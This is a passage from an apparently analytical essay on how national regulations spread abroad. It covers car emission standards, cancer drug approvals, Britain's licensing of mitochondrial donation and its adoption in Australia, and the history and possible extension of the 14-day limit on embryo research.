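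Research in *Frontiers in Pharmacology* that RAPS summarised in 2026 also found that other regulators used different approval routes and evidence thresholds for cancer drugs that the FDA had approved first. The FDA still tends to decide before anyone else. A study in *Health Affairs*, which RAPS reported in July 2026, found that China approved more cancer drugs than the United States from 2020 to 2025, while the FDA approved more first-of-their-kind drugs and usually acted earlier. Other regulators can therefore consult the FDA's decision on a new type of drug before making their own, but it does not bind them.

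### Car emission standards

Exporters can also lead their own countries to adopt a foreign rule. In 1970 the United States adopted limits that would cut three pollutants in car exhaust by 90%, though it postponed full enforcement until 1983. Japan enforced comparable limits in 1978. Germany and Britain, whose manufacturers sold many cars in America, proposed that Europe adopt the American standards. France, which sold few cars in America, vetoed the plan, so Europe wrote its own, more moderate rules.

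Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, counted how many countries had adopted one of these three sets of standards or something stricter. Two had done so by 1976, 46 by 2000 and 67 by 2009. Of those 67, 36 were developing countries. No international agreement required them to, although EU members had to comply under EU law by 1999.

In Saikawa's explanation, a manufacturer that exports cars to a country with emission standards fits catalytic converters to all its cars, because running a second production line without them is inefficient. This puts it at a disadvantage at home against local companies that sell cheaper, dirtier cars, so it lobbies its own government to impose the same standard on everyone. This happened in China, where the car industry sold almost entirely at home until the early 1990s. As exports grew, companies with the technology pressed for regulation,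 and China adopted the European standards in 2000 over the opposition of many domestic firms.

To test this, Saikawa followed 129 countries from 1980 to 2000 with a model similar to the yearly adoption model described earlier. Countries that sent more of their car exports to places with standards were more likely to adopt standards themselves. The estimated coefficient, 1.79, means that a country sending all its car exports to such places had about six times the odds of adopting in a given year as one sending none, which would raise a 1% chance to nearly 6%. Countries with few export markets, and a small share of each, were also quicker to adopt, which suggests that their manufacturers were trying to keep up with rivals.

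Competition is therefore the best-supported route, although among developing countries alone its effects were significant only at the 10% level. Foreign aid, Saikawa's measure of coercion, had no detectable effect, but total aid is a poor measure of pressure over car exhaust. Countries were also more likely to adopt when more others had done so and when they belonged to more environmental organisations, so emulation and learning may have contributed. China's choice of the European version also shows that other countries do not always adopt the rule of the country that regulated first.

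### When companies leave or make a separate version

A company facing a strict rule can comply everywhere, comply only in the strict market, or stop selling there, depending on the costs. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that complying would cost a company $50 million a year. It will comply to stay in a large market where it earns $300 million, but it will leave a mid-sized one where it earns $20 million, unless the smaller country's rule matches the larger one's and compliance there costs nothing extra. A mid-sized country therefore risks losing products if it writes its own strict rule, and risks much less if it adopts a large market's rule or helps to shape it, as Canada did.

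A company gains from making a separate version for less strict markets when the saving is larger than the cost of a second production line. If it sells ten million units in those markets and complying adds $2 to each, selling the compliant version there costs an extra $20 million. That is less than the $30 million a second line would cost, so the company will make one version. If complying adds $5 to each unit, the extra cost is $50 million and the company will make two. Strict rules are therefore most likely to spread when complying adds fairly little to the cost of each unit but a second production line is expensive.

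Companies do make different versions of their products for different markets. Some cosmetics companies left phthalates, a group of chemicals that the EU had banned from cosmetics, in the products they sold in America. Revlon, Estée Lauder and L'Oréal agreed to remove them after an advertising campaign by American consumer and environmental groups, even though the FDA saw no evidence of harm. The European ban gave the campaigners an argument, but it took public pressure to change the American products.

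A large drug trial is so expensive that a company has good reason to design a single one that will satisfy the most demanding regulator it plans to approach. But the company can still choose which regulators to approach. The FDA's rules did not bind Gendicine's maker, which could go on selling in China without meeting them.

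## Licensing a technique that others ban: mitochondrial donation

A drug company that wants American customers needs FDA approval, but a doctor outside Britain doesn't need the HFEA's permission. When Parliament legalized mitochondrial donation in 2015, other governments could ignore the decision without penalty, and nearly all did. Australia passed a similar law in 2022. The United States has blocked the technique since December 2015, and clinics in several other countries sell it without Britain's conditions.

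### How the technique works

Almost all of a person's DNA sits in the nucleus of each cell and comes from both parents. Mitochondria carry a separate set of 37 genes, which children inherit only from their mother. Faults in those genes can damage the heart, brain, muscles or eyes, and about one child in 5,000 is born with a disease of this kind.

A cell has many copies of its mitochondrial DNA, and in some women every copy has a fault. All their children inherit it, although not all become ill. Other women have a mixture of faulty and healthy copies, in proportions that vary from egg to egg, so doctors can test their embryos and choose one with few faulty copies. Testing does not help a woman whose eggs all have many faulty copies.

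Mitochondrial donation lets a woman with faulty mitochondria have a child who is genetically hers. An embryologist removes the nuclear DNA from a healthy donor's egg and replaces it with the mother's. In maternal spindle transfer, this happens before fertilisation. In pronuclear transfer, the method British doctors have used, the embryologist fertilises both eggs first. Some hours later, each egg contains two pronuclei, one holding DNA from the egg and the other DNA from the sperm. The embryologist removes the pronuclei from the donor's egg and replaces them with the pair from the mother's egg. A little of the surrounding fluid moves with them, so the embryo usually also receives a few of the mother's faulty mitochondria.

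### Why people object

A girl born this way will pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children, so the change can last for generations. The RAC had refused since 1985 to consider such changes, and many European countries, though not Britain, have signed a 1997 convention that forbids interventions intended to alter the DNA of a person's descendants. The British government accepted that the change is inherited but declined to call it genetic modification, because the technique leaves the nuclear DNA unchanged.

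The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More on mitochondria* lists the other main worries, including whether the technique affects a child's identity and whether allowing it would lead to other inherited changes being allowed. The council, an independent British body, concluded in 2012 that the treatment would be ethical for affected families if it proved safe and effective enough. People who object to destroying embryos also object to pronuclear transfer because it destroys a fertilised donor egg each time.

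Another objection is that the treatment is unnecessary because a couple can use a donor's whole egg. The child would then have no genetic link to the mother, and people disagree about how much that link matters. After the first results appeared, one scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, which supplies expert comment to journalists, asked what the treatment had cost and whether the clinic suggested donor eggs. The Newcastle doctors who run the programme do list egg donation among a patient's options, along with adoption and not having children.

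### Four reviews and two votes

In 2008 Parliament amended the 1990 Act so that regulations could later permit the technique. In February 2011 the health secretary asked the HFEA for expert views on the technique's safety and effectiveness. The HFEA convened a small panel of scientists and doctors, which reported that April and wanted more experiments first. The panel reported again in 2013, 2014 and 2016, each time checking the new work against its earlier requests.

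The panel did not keep to all of its requests for evidence. In 2011 it asked for tests of pronuclear transfer in monkeys or other primates, but by 2013 it thought such experiments difficult and unnecessary. A sceptic could say the panel lowered its standard of evidence, though it published its reasons and anyone could dispute them.

During 2012 the HFEA consulted the public through workshops, a representative survey, open meetings, a questionnaire and a patient focus group. The government's *Mitochondrial donation consultation* reports that opinion on balance favoured allowing the treatment under careful control, though some people opposed it. The government published draft regulations in February 2014.

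MPs approved the regulations on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, in a free vote without instructions from their parties. The House of Lords followed three weeks later by 280 to 48. The regulations came into force that October, but clinics could not start until the HFEA was satisfied that the techniques were safe enough, so it called its panel together for the fourth time.

According to the HFEA's *Scientific review* (2016), the panel's six members had no direct interest in the outcome. They sent a call for evidence to more than 60 organisations and experts, who had only eight days to reply. They also spoke to seven researchers, four of whom worked in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Much of the evidence for Britain's decision therefore came from laboratories in the United States, which had already blocked the treatment.

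The main scientific worry was reversion, in which the few faulty mitochondria carried over multiply until they are the majority again. Three research groups had grown stem cells from embryos made with these techniques, and the mother's mitochondrial DNA had increased in five of their 31 cell lines, in some cases to nearly 100%. The panel could not rule out the same thing happening in a child. It recommended that clinics "cautiously" adopt the technique for patients who had no acceptable alternative and whose children were likely to die or develop serious disease.

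The HFEA accepted the advice in December 2016 and licensed a clinic in Newcastle in March 2017. The clinic also needs the HFEA's approval for each patient, and a committee reviews the woman's mutation and her family's medical history. This is much harder for a regulator than enforcing the 14-day limit, because the committee has to understand the genetics of each case.

### The first births

The Newcastle team published its results in July 2025, eight years after the clinic got its licence. By then the HFEA had approved all 32 applications it had decided, and four were pending. The clinic had already filtered its patients heavily, so this record doesn't necessarily mean the committee was lenient. *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors had referred 196 women to the programme and that the clinic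 offered 36 of them embryo testing instead.

Of the 32 women, 25 had eggs collected for the procedure and 22 had them fertilised. Three of the 22 had no usable fertilised eggs, so 19 had the procedure. Seven women gave birth to eight children, including identical twins, and another woman was pregnant. Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, report a pregnancy rate of 36% for the 22 women, close to the 41% among 39 women who had their embryos tested. But each embryo placed in the womb after mitochondrial donation was about half as likely to lead to a confirmed pregnancy as a tested embryo.

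The standard test found no faulty mitochondrial DNA in the blood of five of the newborns. The others had 5%, 12% and 16%. Doctors think these levels are too low to cause disease. When they select embryos by testing, they prefer those below 30%. At 18 months, the test detected none in the blood of the child who started at 5%. The 16% level was much higher than expected, because the highest level in 62 embryos made with the same technique but unsuitable for treatment was 3.9%. The cause is unknown, as the amount of fluid carried over during the procedure did not seem to explain the difference.

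All eight children were healthy at birth and developing normally. One later had a heart rhythm disorder and high blood fats, both of which responded to treatment, and another had a form of infant epilepsy that stopped without treatment. Eight children are too few to show whether the technique contributed to either illness. Only two had reached the formal developmental assessment at 18 months. The level of mutated mitochondrial DNA in blood and urine may also differ from the level in the heart or brain.

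Hyslop and colleagues call the treatment a "risk reduction strategy" and don't promise a cure. Follow-up of the children was continuing in 2026. In March 2026, Costa-Borges and Wells wrote in *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies* that recent data still raised questions about whether the technique reliably prevents disease.

### Australia's version

Australia had banned the creation of embryos with genetic material from more than two people since 2002, so mitochondrial donation needed a change in the law. Patients' families campaigned for one, and in March 2022 Parliament passed Maeve's Law, named after a girl with a severe mitochondrial disease. Monash University's *The UK report of the first babies born after mitochondrial donation* estimates that 120,000 Australians carry mutations that put them at risk of passing on such a disease.

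Britain's influence on Australia is easy to document. An Australian Senate committee examined the British system in 2018 and recommended that the government ask the NHMRC, Australia's medical research council, whether the HFEA panel's 2016 findings still reflected the current science. The NHMRC could build on those findings, whereas the HFEA had started from nothing in 2011. Australian scientists had earlier influenced the British review by sending evidence to the panel in London.

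Australia also adopted the basic design of the British rule. A national body grants licences, clinics may use the technique only to avoid serious mitochondrial disease, and treatment without a licence remains a crime. But Australia changed several parts of the rule.

| | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Regulations of 2015 under the 1990 Act | Act of 2022 amending two statutes of 2002 |
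| Licensing body | HFEA | The NHMRC's embryo research committee |
| First use in patients | Treatment, with approval for each patient | A clinical trial, with ordinary treatment left to a later stage |
| Techniques | Spindle and pronuclear transfer | These and three others |
| What the child can learn about the donor | Details that don't identify her, from age 16 | Her identity, from age 18 |

The trial stage is the most important change, and the timing probably explains it. When Australia legislated, Britain had been licensing treatment for five years but had published no clinical results, and the public did not learn of the first British births until 2023. Nobody yet knew whether the treatment worked, so Australia learned more from Britain's reasoning than from its results. It borrowed an assessment of the laboratory evidence and a way of controlling the risk, and required its own evidence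 from patients before treatment became routine.

Expertise also moved to Australia. Mary Herbert, who led the embryology in Newcastle, took a post at Monash University in Melbourne, and in 2023 the Australian government gave a Monash-led programme A$15 million to run the trial. Early in 2025 the programme's clinic obtained a licence for laboratory research and training. Embryologists must practise the technique in the laboratory before the clinic can seek a separate licence to treat women in the trial. When Newcastle reported its eight births, Australia had written the norm into law but was still some way from treating women.

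### The American budget clause

The FDA has claimed authority over this kind of fertility treatment since 2001. A doctor who wants to try it must apply for permission to test an experimental product, as a drug company would. In December 2015 Congress made that impossible with a clause in the law that funds the agency. The clause bars the FDA from spending money to acknowledge any application for research in which scientists intentionally create or modify a human embryo to include a "heritable genetic modification".

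A bar on spending would not have been enough to stop trials, because an application to start one normally takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency objects. The clause therefore treats every such application as never received. It also covers privately funded treatment, whereas the older ban on federal money for embryo research does not restrict privately funded work.

Congress was mainly reacting to a report in April 2015 that Chinese scientists had made the first attempt to edit the genes of human embryos. The clause began in the House of Representatives two months later. Its wording is broad enough to cover mitochondrial donation, because the change can be inherited through daughters. American politicians had also fought over embryo research for decades, and a clause in a spending bill was an easy way for opponents to win, since few members would vote down a whole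 budget to remove it. A House subcommittee left it out of its draft in 2019, but the full committee put it back within weeks, and Congress has kept renewing it.

In the United States, the FDA asked the National Academies for a report on the ethics of the technique, and in February 2016 their committee concluded that cautious trials would be ethically permissible. It recommended transferring only male embryos at first, since men do not pass on their mitochondria. Britain imposed no such restriction, and four of the eight Newcastle children are girls. But by the time the American committee reported, the FDA could no longer accept applications involving embryos of either sex.

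American lawyers and patients still argue about the result. Macintosh (2026) argues in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility* that the legal barriers harm infertile patients and their children. This differs from the case Parliament accepted, because British law doesn't allow the technique to treat infertility either.

### Treatment without the British conditions

The first birth after spindle transfer to avoid a mitochondrial disease took place outside Britain. John Zhang, a doctor at a New York clinic, made the embryo in New York, transferred it to the mother in Mexico, and announced the birth in September 2016. He told reporters that in Mexico "there are no rules", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *This Rogue Doctor Wants to Charge Women $100,000*. The baby had low levels of the faulty DNA in the tissues that doctors tested, but the parents declined further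 routine testing, so the birth has added little to the evidence on long-term safety.

Zhang was also one of the seven researchers who spoke to the HFEA's panel that year. He then began to promote the technique to older women with no mitochondrial disease. In August 2017 the FDA told him to stop, as the Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go* describes. The FDA could act because he worked in New York, but it had no such authority over clinics abroad.

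By 2016, a clinic in Kyiv was using mitochondrial donation to treat infertility. BioEdge's *Ethics ignored in '3-person embryo' technique* reports that ethics committees had approved this, but that the clinic had not waited for peer review. Three years later, the clinic's own doctors reported that the technique did not improve the chances of women aged 37 and over (Mullin, 2019, *Controversial '3-Parent Baby' Fertility Technique Fails to Deliver for Older Women*). Clinics kept selling it. BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation* reports advertisements in 2026 from the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine, at more than £5,000 for each embryo transfer. A British fertility counsellor told BioNews that more of her patients were asking about it and had assumed it was similar to standard IVF.

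More careful work took place in Greece, where a pilot study of infertile couples led to six births. In one child, the mother's mitochondrial DNA had risen to between 40% and 60%. This did no harm because the mothers in the study had healthy mitochondria. If a woman had a serious mutation, a similar rise could bring her child close to the level at which disease becomes likely. Britain forbids using the technique to treat infertility, but the Greek results are some of the best evidence for the British panel's concern about reversion.

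### Expert reviews and the moral question

Mitochondrial donation is a good test of how far scientific capacity helps a regulator's rules spread to other countries, because the HFEA had so much of it. The authority could recruit specialists, question researchers from several countries and publish its reasoning in enough detail for others to check. Any government could use the resulting reviews for free. They saved years of work for a country that already wanted to allow the technique, and Australia used them this way.

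The HFEA's scientists reviewed safety and effectiveness, however. They assumed that an inherited change could be acceptable at some level of risk. Someone who thinks it wrong at any level of risk can accept all their findings and still vote against the treatment. In Britain, Parliament decided whether such a change was acceptable at all, and more than a quarter of the MPs who took part voted no. A foreign legislature can reuse the panel's data, but it has to debate the moral question itself.

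The 14-day limit avoided this difficulty because people who disliked embryo research could accept it without approving more of that research. A government that licenses mitochondrial donation has to endorse the procedure itself. Better evidence could still persuade people who object mainly on safety grounds, so the health of the Newcastle children matters outside Britain. That evidence will take a long time to collect, because nobody will see what the girls pass on to their own children until the first of them are adults.

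## Legitimacy at home and its limits abroad

Legitimacy is acceptance of a body's right to make a rule, whether or not one agrees with the rule. An opponent of mitochondrial donation can think the law Parliament approved in 2015 is wrong but still legitimate, because they accept that Parliament was entitled to decide.

People may accept a body's right to decide because its procedure was fair, for example because those affected had a hearing and elected representatives had the final say. They may also accept it because its decisions turned out well. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew a similar distinction between input and output legitimacy. The FDA's standing after thalidomide owed much to the results of its decisions. In 1984 a British committee on embryo research could point only to procedure, because regulated embryo research had no results yet.

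Foreign governments can observe good results more easily than fair procedure. They can count births, accidents and prosecutions, though they may have to wait years. Officials abroad can also read a committee's report and look up how MPs voted, but these records don't show whether people felt heard. Foreign citizens also took no part in the procedure, so a German voter has no reason to feel bound by a consultation in London.

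### A philosopher in the chair

The Warnock committee's report came out on 18 July 1984. Hansard (1984) records the government's assurance that the members came from a wide range of professions and interests. In the Progress Educational Trust's *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14 day rule*, Warnock said that opponents of embryo research would not have trusted a committee led by a doctor or scientist, because they thought such people had no regard for morality.

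Warnock did not claim that philosophers had the answers. The philosopher Peter Singer and his co-author Deane Wells had proposed that governments appoint experts in ethics, meaning people who reason well and know the main moral theories. In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, Warnock (1985) replied that the only reason to call them experts would be to make others accept their conclusions without question. People do not give up beliefs about birth and family that way. She also thought a united committee would have been unrepresentative. The seven members who objected to some or all embryo research published their reasons in the same volume as the majority's.

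The committee had to recommend laws that Parliament might pass and the police could enforce. Abortion was outside its remit, so it formally stayed out of the most bitter moral dispute of the time. Many witnesses wanted to discuss when life begins, whether an embryo has rights, or whether it is a person. Warnock thought these sounded like questions of fact but were really about how people ought to treat embryos. Eggs and sperm are also alive and human, so the fact that an embryo is alive does not settle how people ought to treat it.

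The majority gave the embryo a "special status", with more protection than other human tissue but less than a person. Scientists would need a licence for each project and would have to show that they could not do the work without human embryos. In *The Embryo and the Regulator*, a 2024 speech, HFEA chief executive Thompson points out that the 1990 Act mentions embryos about 300 times but never uses the phrase "special status".

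Warnock's committee allowed embryo research partly on utilitarian grounds, because the medical benefits were large. But utilitarian reasoning about pain could not produce a time limit, since it would let scientists keep embryos under anaesthetic for weeks, which nobody would tolerate. Warnock called the choice of 14 days "not utilitarian at all, but intuitive, and, perhaps, sentimental".

The committee did not simply follow the opinions it received. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) reports a tally of letters from official files released in 2016, in which eight correspondents supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos. Warnock thought that people who write in tend to be the most certain, and that the less certain majority stays quiet.

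The files also contain a private note in which the committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, reported that Warnock personally saw no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage, but recognised that public feeling required controls and probably a cut-off. One can read this as a chair setting aside her own opinion, as a fair procedure requires, though a critic could equally say that Warnock was looking for the smallest concession the public would accept.

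### From Powell's bill to the free vote

Parliament nearly rejected the committee's approach. On 15 February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for the second reading of a bill from Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister who then sat as an Ulster Unionist. The bill would have allowed people to create or keep an embryo only to help a particular woman have a child. Hansard (1985) records petitions against embryo research that day, including one with more than 3,000 signatures from a Birmingham constituency. The bill failed because opponents delayed it until it ran out of time. If it had passed, Britain would have banned embryo research five years before Germany did.

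Scientists, doctors and patients who supported embryo research founded a campaign group called Progress in 1985, and Franklin describes Warnock and McLaren as lobbying almost constantly until 1990. The government promised a free vote on whether to ban the research or license it. According to Hansard, the research was already lawful, so either choice would restrict it.

The bill went first to the House of Lords, which backed embryo research by 234 votes to 80 in February 1990. Opening the Commons debate on 2 April, the health secretary, Kenneth Clarke, called the bill one of the most significant government measures in 20 years, according to Hansard (1990). Later that month a London team reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid inherited disease, so MPs had a medical result to consider when they voted on 23 April. They rejected a ban by 364 votes to 193. *Embryo Experiments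 1990 vote*, a page by the Christian Institute, a campaign group, gives 366 to 195, probably because it includes the two MPs on each side who counted the votes.

Since 1985, votes for a ban had fallen by only 45, while votes for research had risen by 298. Powell's bill had come up on a Friday, when many MPs are away, and there had been a general election since. Supporters of research seem to have won mainly by persuading the undecided and getting more MPs to attend, rather than by converting opponents. The Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 day rule* reports that Warnock partly credited the delay, saying that six years had given the public time to get used to the idea.

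In June 1990 the Labour MP Frank Field proposed an amendment to allow research only on embryos left over from IVF. According to Hansard, he presented this as a compromise, not a ban. The amendment failed, but most other countries with a 14-day limit have a rule closer to Field's than to the one MPs passed.

### What Germany prohibited

Germany passed its Embryo Protection Act in the same year. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) calls it the most restrictive European law on assisted reproduction. Doctors could create only as many embryos as they would transfer to the woman who supplied the eggs, and never more than three. In principle this left no spare embryos for scientists to study or for couples to dispute. The law also banned surrogacy and any use of an embryo that did not serve the embryo's survival. Since this left no embryo research to license, Germany did not need an equivalent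 of the HFEA for that purpose.

The Germans had also debated the subject, and a government commission under Ernst Benda, a former president of the Constitutional Court, reported on IVF and genetic technology in 1985. But German legislators started from a different principle. In Jasanoff's account, German constitutional law entitles the embryo to full human dignity from the moment the nuclei of egg and sperm fuse. If that is right, no committee can trade the embryo's protection against medical benefits, however fair its procedure. Germans were also more anxious about selecting human lives by their supposed worth, as the Nazis had done.

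Germany later had to decide what to do about research that its neighbours allowed. In 2002 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, let scientists import embryonic stem cells made abroad before a fixed date. The date meant that nobody would destroy an embryo to supply German laboratories, but scientists could still use cells from embryos already destroyed.

British rules also apply only in Britain. The HFEA refused to let Diane Blood use sperm that doctors had taken from her dying husband, because he had not given the consent that British law required. In 1997 she won the right under European law to take the sperm to Belgium, where she conceived two children. The rule remained legitimate and in force in Britain, but Blood avoided it by travelling.

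### The Oviedo Convention

European governments also negotiated a rival set of rules. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997. About thirty countries have ratified it, but Britain has neither signed nor ratified it.

Article 18 leaves each country to decide whether to allow research on embryos outside the body. A country that allows it must give the embryos "adequate protection" and may not let scientists create embryos for research. Article 13 forbids any intervention that aims to change the genome of a person's descendants. The 1990 Act already conflicted with the ban on creating embryos for research, and mitochondrial donation would later raise a problem under Article 13.

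Germany has not signed either, but for nearly the opposite reason. Critics there thought the convention protected people too weakly, especially patients who take part in research but cannot consent. The treaty therefore lacks the signatures of both the most permissive large country in western Europe and one of the strictest.

The convention does not mention 14 days, so a country can ratify it and keep the British limit, as Spain has done. A country cannot easily ratify it and also allow the creation of embryos for research or mitochondrial donation. Most European countries were willing to join the convention, so this fits the way British rules spread in Europe. The convention cannot be the original cause, because Spain had already restricted the creation of embryos in 1988. But joining it made later changes harder, since a government would have to leave the convention or argue that its text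 allowed the practice.

### National styles of decision

Jasanoff, who studies science and public policy at Harvard, attributes these differences to each country's settled way of handling uncertainty about new technology. In the United States, clinics and companies mostly try things first, and courts deal with disputes afterwards. Britain's Parliament sets a framework and leaves difficult cases to expert bodies such as the HFEA. German legislators try to write laws so clear that doubtful cases never arise. In *Borderlands of Life*, a later comparison of the same countries, Jasanoff and Metzler trace the differences to what each constitution implies about the state's duties towards human life.

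On this view, legitimacy is partly local. A licensing committee that weighs cases one by one reassures the British, but many Germans would see it as a failure to decide a matter of principle. A foreign government that copied the HFEA would get a regulator with the same powers, but not the habits that make people in Britain trust it. This helps explain why so few countries copied it.

A stable national style should not produce opposite answers within a few years, yet the British political system came close to a German-style ban in 1985. The British public also doesn't trust every expert body as it trusts the HFEA. After 1996, when it emerged that government advisers had wrongly predicted that mad cow disease would not spread to people, the public turned against genetically modified food. Americans accepted the same food readily, yet their president restricted federal money for stem cell research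 in 2001. Jasanoff attributes this exception to the president's need to keep anti-abortion voters, an explanation that relies heavily on ordinary politics rather than national style.

Her best reply is that a style describes how a country decides, not what it decides. When Britain lost confidence in its food experts, it appointed a broader advisory commission and held a national debate, then went back to approving crops case by case. Her reply seems right, and it makes the theory useful for predicting whether a country will copy a regulator, but less so for predicting whether it will copy a rule, because countries with very different styles can write the same number into their laws.

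### Who sets the question

J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University, makes a more basic criticism of how experts lead such debates. *Limits of Responsibility* (Hurlbut 2015) discusses a call by biologists and ethicists for a worldwide moratorium on heritable genetic engineering. The group had met privately in California and described its members as "interested stakeholders". In *CRISPR Democracy*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Hurlbut, Jasanoff and the bioengineer Krishanu Saha argue that the Asilomar meeting of 1975 is a bad model for such decisions because it implies that scientists may go as far as they like unless they identify a technical danger. In their view, the human genome does not belong to science, so scientists should not decide alone which questions the public gets to discuss.

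Hurlbut's 2017 book, *Experiments in Democracy*, extends the argument to embryos. *Disciplining Bioethics*, a 2018 review of the book, describes the chapters as case studies of the role scientists and ethicists played in more than forty years of American debate.

Franklin's archive suggests that Britain was open to similar criticism. Before the decisive discussion in November 1983, civil servants gave the committee papers that distinguished the whole fertilised egg from the "embryo proper", the small group of cells that forms the body. A diagram of twelve stages ended with the disc in which the primitive streak appears. Officials had written that they should not steer the committee, but anyone who accepted their vocabulary was already close to thinking that the early embryo mattered less. Franklin believes that McLaren's expertise probably lay behind this framing. Croft herself said in 2008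 that the 14-day limit "isn't really a justifiable position intellectually".

Franklin replies that critics who call the limit arbitrary misunderstand what such lines are for. Biology cannot supply a moral boundary, so any line would be partly a choice, and a workable law needs one that people can understand and later change. The process also differed from Asilomar. Ministers picked the committee and gave most of the seats to non-scientists. Opponents of research sat on it and published their dissents. Campaigners attacked the term "pre-embryo" in public for six years, and the final decision lay with MPs who had already shown they were willing to vote the other way.

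Wider participation would answer more of Hurlbut's objection. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics is reviewing the 14-day limit, and its public dialogue included both a Citizens' Summit of more than 100 people who broadly represented the population and conversations with groups that consultations often miss. The Warnock committee had relied largely on organisations and on people who chose to write. Even so, the council chose the topic, and after days of learning about embryos, the participants knew more about them than the average voter does.

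Hurlbut's criticism is stronger when a rule spreads to another country. British opponents of the limit could lobby their MPs, and they lost a vote. American scientists stop at 14 days because of professional guidelines, but there was never a federal vote on the limit, so for Americans it is a rule set by experts.

### Whether a legitimate process makes a rule exportable

Admirers of the Warnock committee sometimes suggest that its limit spread because its process was careful. That can be true only if British people accepted the process, foreign governments knew about it, and it influenced their decisions.

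The Nuffield Council credits the ethical foundations in the Warnock Report for the Act's long life, and Thompson says that allowing research under tight regulation remains widely supported in Britain. But this support came too late to explain the first adoption abroad. When Spain legislated in 1988, Britain had no statute, and the Commons had opposed embryo research in its most recent vote on the subject. Spain's legislators may have admired the report, but they could not have been copying a settlement that the British public had accepted.

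Foreign governments could find out about the process. Warnock described it in an American journal within about a year of the report, and New Zealand's officials had started reading the report even earlier. The law professor Emma Cave calls it a pioneering regulatory model relevant to other countries.

There is much less evidence that the process influenced their decisions. China and Japan put the limit into ministry guidelines without a parliamentary struggle like Britain's. If their officials were emulating Britain, they relied on the committee's prestige without copying its method, and a different respected source might have done as well. The American board of 1979 had also consulted widely, but its proposal never became federal law.

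Countries that did hold their own debates often reached a different answer. Germany kept its ban. Italy's parliament banned embryo research in 2004, and a referendum on loosening the law failed the next year because only about a quarter of voters took part. In Switzerland, where the limit is seven days, about two thirds of voters approved a law on stem cell research in 2004. The Swiss law has a better claim to public consent than the British one, yet no other country that Matthews and Gallego Marquez surveyed has the same limit.

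A comparison within Britain weakens the claim just as much. Mitochondrial donation went through a process at least as thorough as the one behind the 14-day limit, yet spread far less. The two rules differ more in what a foreign government must do to adopt them than in how fairly Parliament made them.

A fair process probably does help in a more limited way, by making a rule more likely to last at home. The losing side in 1990 had been heard, published its case and voted, and it never came close to reversing the result. Governments that legislated in the 2000s could therefore point to a limit that had worked in Britain for more than a decade. If Powell's bill had become law in 1985, they would have had only a committee report that the British Parliament had rejected.

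## How early regulators lose influence

Even a long-established national rule or regulator can lose influence. Research may advance until the rule blocks it, a government may end its regulator's role because another body does the same job, or a country or bloc with a larger market may adopt a stricter rule that companies and foreign legislators follow instead.

### When scientists reached the limit

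In 2016 two research groups kept human embryos alive until about day 13, so the 14-day limit began to stop experiments that scientists could nearly do. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) explains that the groups had not fully reproduced normal development, because the embryos grew without womb tissue. Researchers are now testing cultures that include cells from the womb lining, and others have grown monkey embryos to about 27 days. The council's reviews found no study that had kept a human embryo past day 14, even in countries that might permit it. Scientists therefore still seem to observe the limit, although some may have stopped only because they could not keep the embryos alive longer.

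Calls to change the 14-day rule came quickly, as described in *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017). The main argument is that researchers need to study the next two weeks, when the first organs begin to grow and errors may cause birth defects and miscarriages. According to *Human embryo research* (2023), an article by the law firm Bristows, researchers can study aborted foetuses only from after day 28, so they know very little about the two weeks before. A 28-day limit would extend research only far enough to cover that gap.

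The first British response was unenthusiastic. The Nuffield Council held a workshop on the question, and its former chair, Jonathan Montgomery, wrote that Parliament was unlikely to change the law without "a much more clearly articulated scientific case", according to the Nuffield Foundation.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) was the first to relax the 14-day limit on human embryo research, when the 2021 edition of its guidelines took work past that point off the list of prohibited research. It set no new limit, but called for public discussion in each country and left the decision to national law and specialist review. The change mattered most in the United States, where only guidelines had held scientists to the limit.

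National advisers then began to propose specific limits. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended 28 days in autumn 2023. A year later the HFEA proposed letting researchers apply, case by case, to keep embryos for up to 28 days (BioNews, 2024). The HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, said that Parliament would also have to remove or change the Act's reference to the primitive streak. Otherwise a new limit would achieve almost nothing, since scientists would still have to stop when the streak appeared.

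On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics finished its review and recommended a maximum of 30 days. The extra time would let scientists study the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Anyone who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a specific limit for the project, and the HFEA would make that limit an enforceable condition of the licence.

Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, objected in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that the public had heard about the benefits from the scientists who stood to gain most. She thinks similar promises scientists made about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. She also doubted that the 14-day limit had ever been a moral constraint, because it hardly restricted anyone for most of its existence. The limit's history supports her on that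 last point. Her doubt about the benefits is harder to settle, since nobody can show what the research would find until it is done.

### What has changed in law

No country appears to have extended its limit on embryo research. Danielle Hamm, the Nuffield Council's director, wrote in PoliticsHome's *We're reviewing the 14-day limit on human embryo research* that many countries were exploring reform but none had acted.

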